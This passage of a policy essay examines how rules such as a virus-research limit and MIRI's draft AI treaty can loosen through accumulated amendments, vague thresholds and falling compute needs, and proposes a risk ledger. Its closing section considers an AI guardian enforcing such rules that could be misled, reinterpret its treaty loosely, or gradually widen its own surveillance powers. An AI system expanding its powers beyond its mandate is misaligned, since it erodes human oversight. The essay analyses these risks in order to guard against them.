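The authority could instead collect three estimates, from the applicant, a leading critic and an independent laboratory, and enter the middle one. If the three are 0.03, 0.4 and 0.09, the entry is 0.09, and neither side gains by exaggerating further. This works only if the laboratory really is independent, which may be hard to ensure in a small field where most experts have worked for the applicants or would like to.

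### Loosening without an amendment

When officials stretch a word such as "low-risk", the text stays the same and the authority has nothing to enter in the ledger.

Numerical limits leave less room for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction. The paper notes that treaties often use numerical caps to prevent disputes over wording, such as the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union set for underground nuclear tests in 1974.

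A numerical threshold can also become weaker if its reference point becomes vague. Zhu found that one of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to refer to speeding up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but now refers only to "historical rates". Google said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. If progress by 2028 were already 1.8 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, the old wording would put the threshold at about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. A reader who counted 2028 as historical could double that year's rate instead, which would put the threshold at 3.6 times the 2020 to 2024 rate.

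Lawmakers could also attach sample cases to a rule when they adopt it. Suppose they write 30 imaginary applications and refuse 20 of them. Every few years, officials who haven't seen the answers decide the same cases under current practice. If they refuse only 14, practice has loosened even though the text hasn't changed, and the authority can enter the difference in the ledger. The idea is untested, and lawmakers would have to keep some of the cases secret so that officials couldn't learn the answers.

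The rule can also weaken because circumstances change. MIRI's draft treaty bans training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after five years a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one trained today with 243 times as many operations. To keep the original protection, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After a little more than four years it would reach 10²², where the draft's approval and monitoring requirements now begin.

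An amendment ledger would record nothing during this process, because no one would have amended the rule. Scher and colleagues want to slow the process by banning much of the research behind it, and to have a technical body test models trained within the limits so that it can see when the limits have become too loose. The remedy for the ledger is to re-estimate the total risk every year and count outside changes in the budget too. A better vaccine would free up some room, and an easier way to make the virus would use some up. Applicants would complain if a discovery elsewhere used up the room they had counted on, but the budget is meant to limit the danger, and such a discovery increases the danger even if no one amends the rule.

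### Amending the review

The authority could also raise the risk budget from 0.5 to 0.6, or exempt "technical" changes from the ledger, through small amendments with decent reasons behind them. Neither amendment adds any risk on the day it passes, so a review of risk alone would approve both.

The best reply is to require the harder procedure for any change to the limits, the method of estimation, the choice of estimators or the records. Lawmakers could also delay such changes until after the next election, so that those who vote for more room under the limits can't use it in the same term. A determined two-thirds majority could still abolish the ledger, but it would have to do so openly, in a single vote that people could recognise as abolition.

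### How draft AI treaties let their limits change

Several researchers have proposed international limits on AI training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals and recommends requiring oversight of development above a threshold of computing power.

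No government has adopted anything like this. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the AI dialogue the United States and China agreed to in September has no enforcement or verification mechanism. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the two presidents later agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten understanding is a poor start for a ledger because there is no original text to compare later practice with.

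MIRI's draft has detailed provisions for changing its own limits. They differ from those in Articles III, IV and XIV of an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| | Earlier version | MIRI's draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 15 countries | The United States and China at first |
| Urgent change to a training limit | The director-general can make it at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the council approves | The same, except that any one member of the council can block approval |
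| Exemption for a training run above the ban | Two-thirds of the council must approve | The technical body can grant it unless a council member vetoes it |
| Change to the main text | Any country can block it | The council must agree unanimously, and other countries have no vote |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

In the earlier version, an exemption for one medical project needed ten votes out of 15. Raising the limit for everyone seems to have needed only a majority of the members present, which could be as few as six. An applicant who lost the vote on an exemption might have done better to ask for a higher limit.

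Scher and colleagues say the newer draft can resist short-term pressure to relax its limits, because the council can change them only by consensus. This is probably right if only one government wants the change. Consensus gives much less protection if both want it, and governments with large AI industries may well come under the same pressure at the same time. They could also trade exemptions, with one government getting its self-driving cars exempted and the other its medical research. The draft's articles on training limits and revision set no ceiling on the combined size of such exemptions and don't require anyone to compare the current limits with the original ones.

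The veto also makes the limit harder to tighten. If the director-general cuts the limit because of a discovery that makes training much more efficient, the cut lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China accept it. If the limit gets weaker every year that nobody changes it, a veto on changes favours weakening. The council could instead keep a cut in force until both governments agree to lift it, while still requiring both to agree to a rise. But a government might then use cuts to hold back its rival, so each has good reason to want a veto in both directions.

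### When the original rule is out of date

A fixed baseline can preserve a rule that was too strict from the beginning. Suppose the virus authority has used 0.45 of its budget when new experiments show that the virus spreads only a tenth as easily as previously thought, which makes every risk in the ledger ten times smaller. The authority should apply the new estimate to both the original rule and the amendments. The original risk becomes 0.1 in 10,000, and the amendments have added 0.045. If the budget stays at 0.5, the authority could pass fifty more amendments of the same average size as the first five, and the total would be about 0.6, less than the 1 that lawmakers originally accepted.

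The authority keeps every entry and applies its better evidence to everything, so this isn't the same as restarting the count. New evidence can also show that the original rule was too weak. If the original risk was really 3 in 10,000, a ledger of additions alone would leave out most of the danger, so the authority needs to report the total as well.

A budget also ignores benefits. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10 million people. An amendment that adds 0.09 in 10,000 to the annual risk would then cause 90 deaths a year on average. If it lets laboratories develop vaccines that save 500 lives a year, it is worth having even if the budget is gone. And if earlier applicants used up the budget on minor conveniences, the vaccine laboratory has to persuade the legislature because it applied late. This is a drawback, but the budget determines only which procedure applies, and a legislature that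 understands the numbers can approve the vaccine work. But if the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the same amendment would cause 9,000 deaths a year on average, and the legislature should refuse it.

A firm budget could even help some good amendments pass, by reducing what Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency.

Tightening the rule later should probably restore some of the room for further amendments, but not all of it. If it restored none, the ledger would overstate the risk and the authority would have less reason to add safeguards. But full credit would understate the risk if a safeguard worked less well than expected. Suppose the ledger is at 0.45 and the authority adds a second inspection, which its staff expect to remove 0.3. With full credit the total falls to 0.15, and three more amendments bring it back up to 0.42. If the second inspection never finds anything the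 first one missed, the true total is 0.72.

American pollution law can safely give credit for cuts because officials can measure how much less a factory emits. For a virus laboratory, a reasonable compromise might be to give a safeguard half credit once tests show that it works. The inspection would then bring the total down to 0.30, leaving room for two more amendments but not three. If the authority later dropped the inspection, it would have to add the 0.15 back.

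### Other ways to limit the total

Rule-makers can limit accumulation without a ledger. The table shows what would happen if applicants asked for the same twelve amendments, one a year.

| Method | Yearly risk after twelve years, per 10,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A bright line that allows no added risk | 1 | It blocks good changes too |
| Each relaxation expires after five years unless renewed | 1.45 if the authority renews none, 2.08 if it renews all | Renewal can become routine |
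| At most one amendment every three years | 1.36 | All twelve could still pass in 36 years |
| A review of the whole rule every five years | Depends on what the reviewers decide | They may compare the rule with the last review |

A bright line requires no estimates that people could dispute. It holds best where there is a natural place to stop, so "no nuclear explosions" is easier to defend than "no explosions above 150 kilotons". A limit of 10²⁴ operations has no natural stopping place, and Scher and colleagues say their numbers are only best guesses, so it needs some other protection as well.

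If a relaxation has an expiry date, its supporters have to win again every few years to keep it, so inaction favours safety. But some permissions have effects that outlast them. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a dangerous AI model, controls on training are no longer enough, and governments must also control how people use it. The model would still exist after a five-year permission to train it had expired. Expiry dates therefore work much better for changes to, say, inspection intervals than for permissions that produce research results or trained models.

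Limiting the pace of change gives people time to learn from each step. This is useful if small failures are common, as engine shutdowns were for the aviation regulators. But if the only clear warning is the catastrophe itself, people learn almost nothing from three years without an incident between amendments. A slow procedure for tightening the rules is also dangerous when outside progress is fast.

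Periodic reviews are common in arms control. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never amended it, but they meet every five years to review it. MIRI's draft has a review every three years, though Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter. If the authority passed an amendment every three months, it could pass all twelve before the first review. The delegates would also need to see the original rule beside the current one, or they would probably discuss only what had changed since they last met.

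These methods work better together than alone. A sensible combination for the virus rule might be a bright line against experiments with irreversible results and expiry dates for changes that are easy to reverse. For the rest, reviewers might keep a ledger and recalculate it every few years. This is a judgment about which weaknesses offset each other, since nobody seems to have compared these methods on rules of this kind.

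### If an AI guardian enforces the rule

A guardian could keep the ledger better than any agency, because it could recalculate the whole arrangement for every proposal and never lose an old entry. It could also decide the sample cases every day, which would quickly expose any change in how it read the rule.

But the design depends on different people doing the estimating, the record-keeping and the enforcing, and a guardian might do all three. If someone persuaded it that amendments were safer than they are, the ledger would wrongly show room for more, and no one else would be keeping count. Outside estimators could check its numbers, but if the guardian is far more capable than they are, the middle of three estimates may be less accurate than the guardian's own. Keeping that check would mean accepting some less accurate decisions.

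A guardian also has to interpret the rule. The closest proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, discusses how AI agents that obey the text of treaties should interpret it. Under international law, interpreters take account of how the parties have applied a treaty since signing it, if their conduct shows that they agree on its meaning. A guardian that followed this method could treat ten unopposed exemptions as evidence that the treaty permits an eleventh. To avoid this, lawmakers could have the guardian put each hard case to a fresh copy of its original version, as the Forethought paper suggests, and record every difference between the two answers in the ledger as an amendment. Governments would then have to vote for any loosening of the rule.

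Strict enforcement also makes mistakes in the budget more serious. A human agency that had reached its limit might quietly allow an urgent vaccine trial, but a guardian would stop it. People would therefore need a fast emergency approval process that the guardian would obey, and anyone who wanted to loosen the rule would try to use it too.

Finally, the guardian's own powers could grow in small steps. MIRI's draft has no AI guardian, but it lets the technical body redefine which activities are dangerous, and Scher and colleagues expect that research restrictions may have to expand if new kinds of AI appear. A guardian might ask to inspect private workshops after it finds a virus in one, then to read suppliers' emails, and later to read everyone's emails. Each request could reduce the risk, so the ledger would record it as a tightening and perhaps even give credit for it. A second ledger would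 have to compare the guardian's powers with its original mandate, for example by counting the people it may watch and the buildings it may enter without a court's permission.
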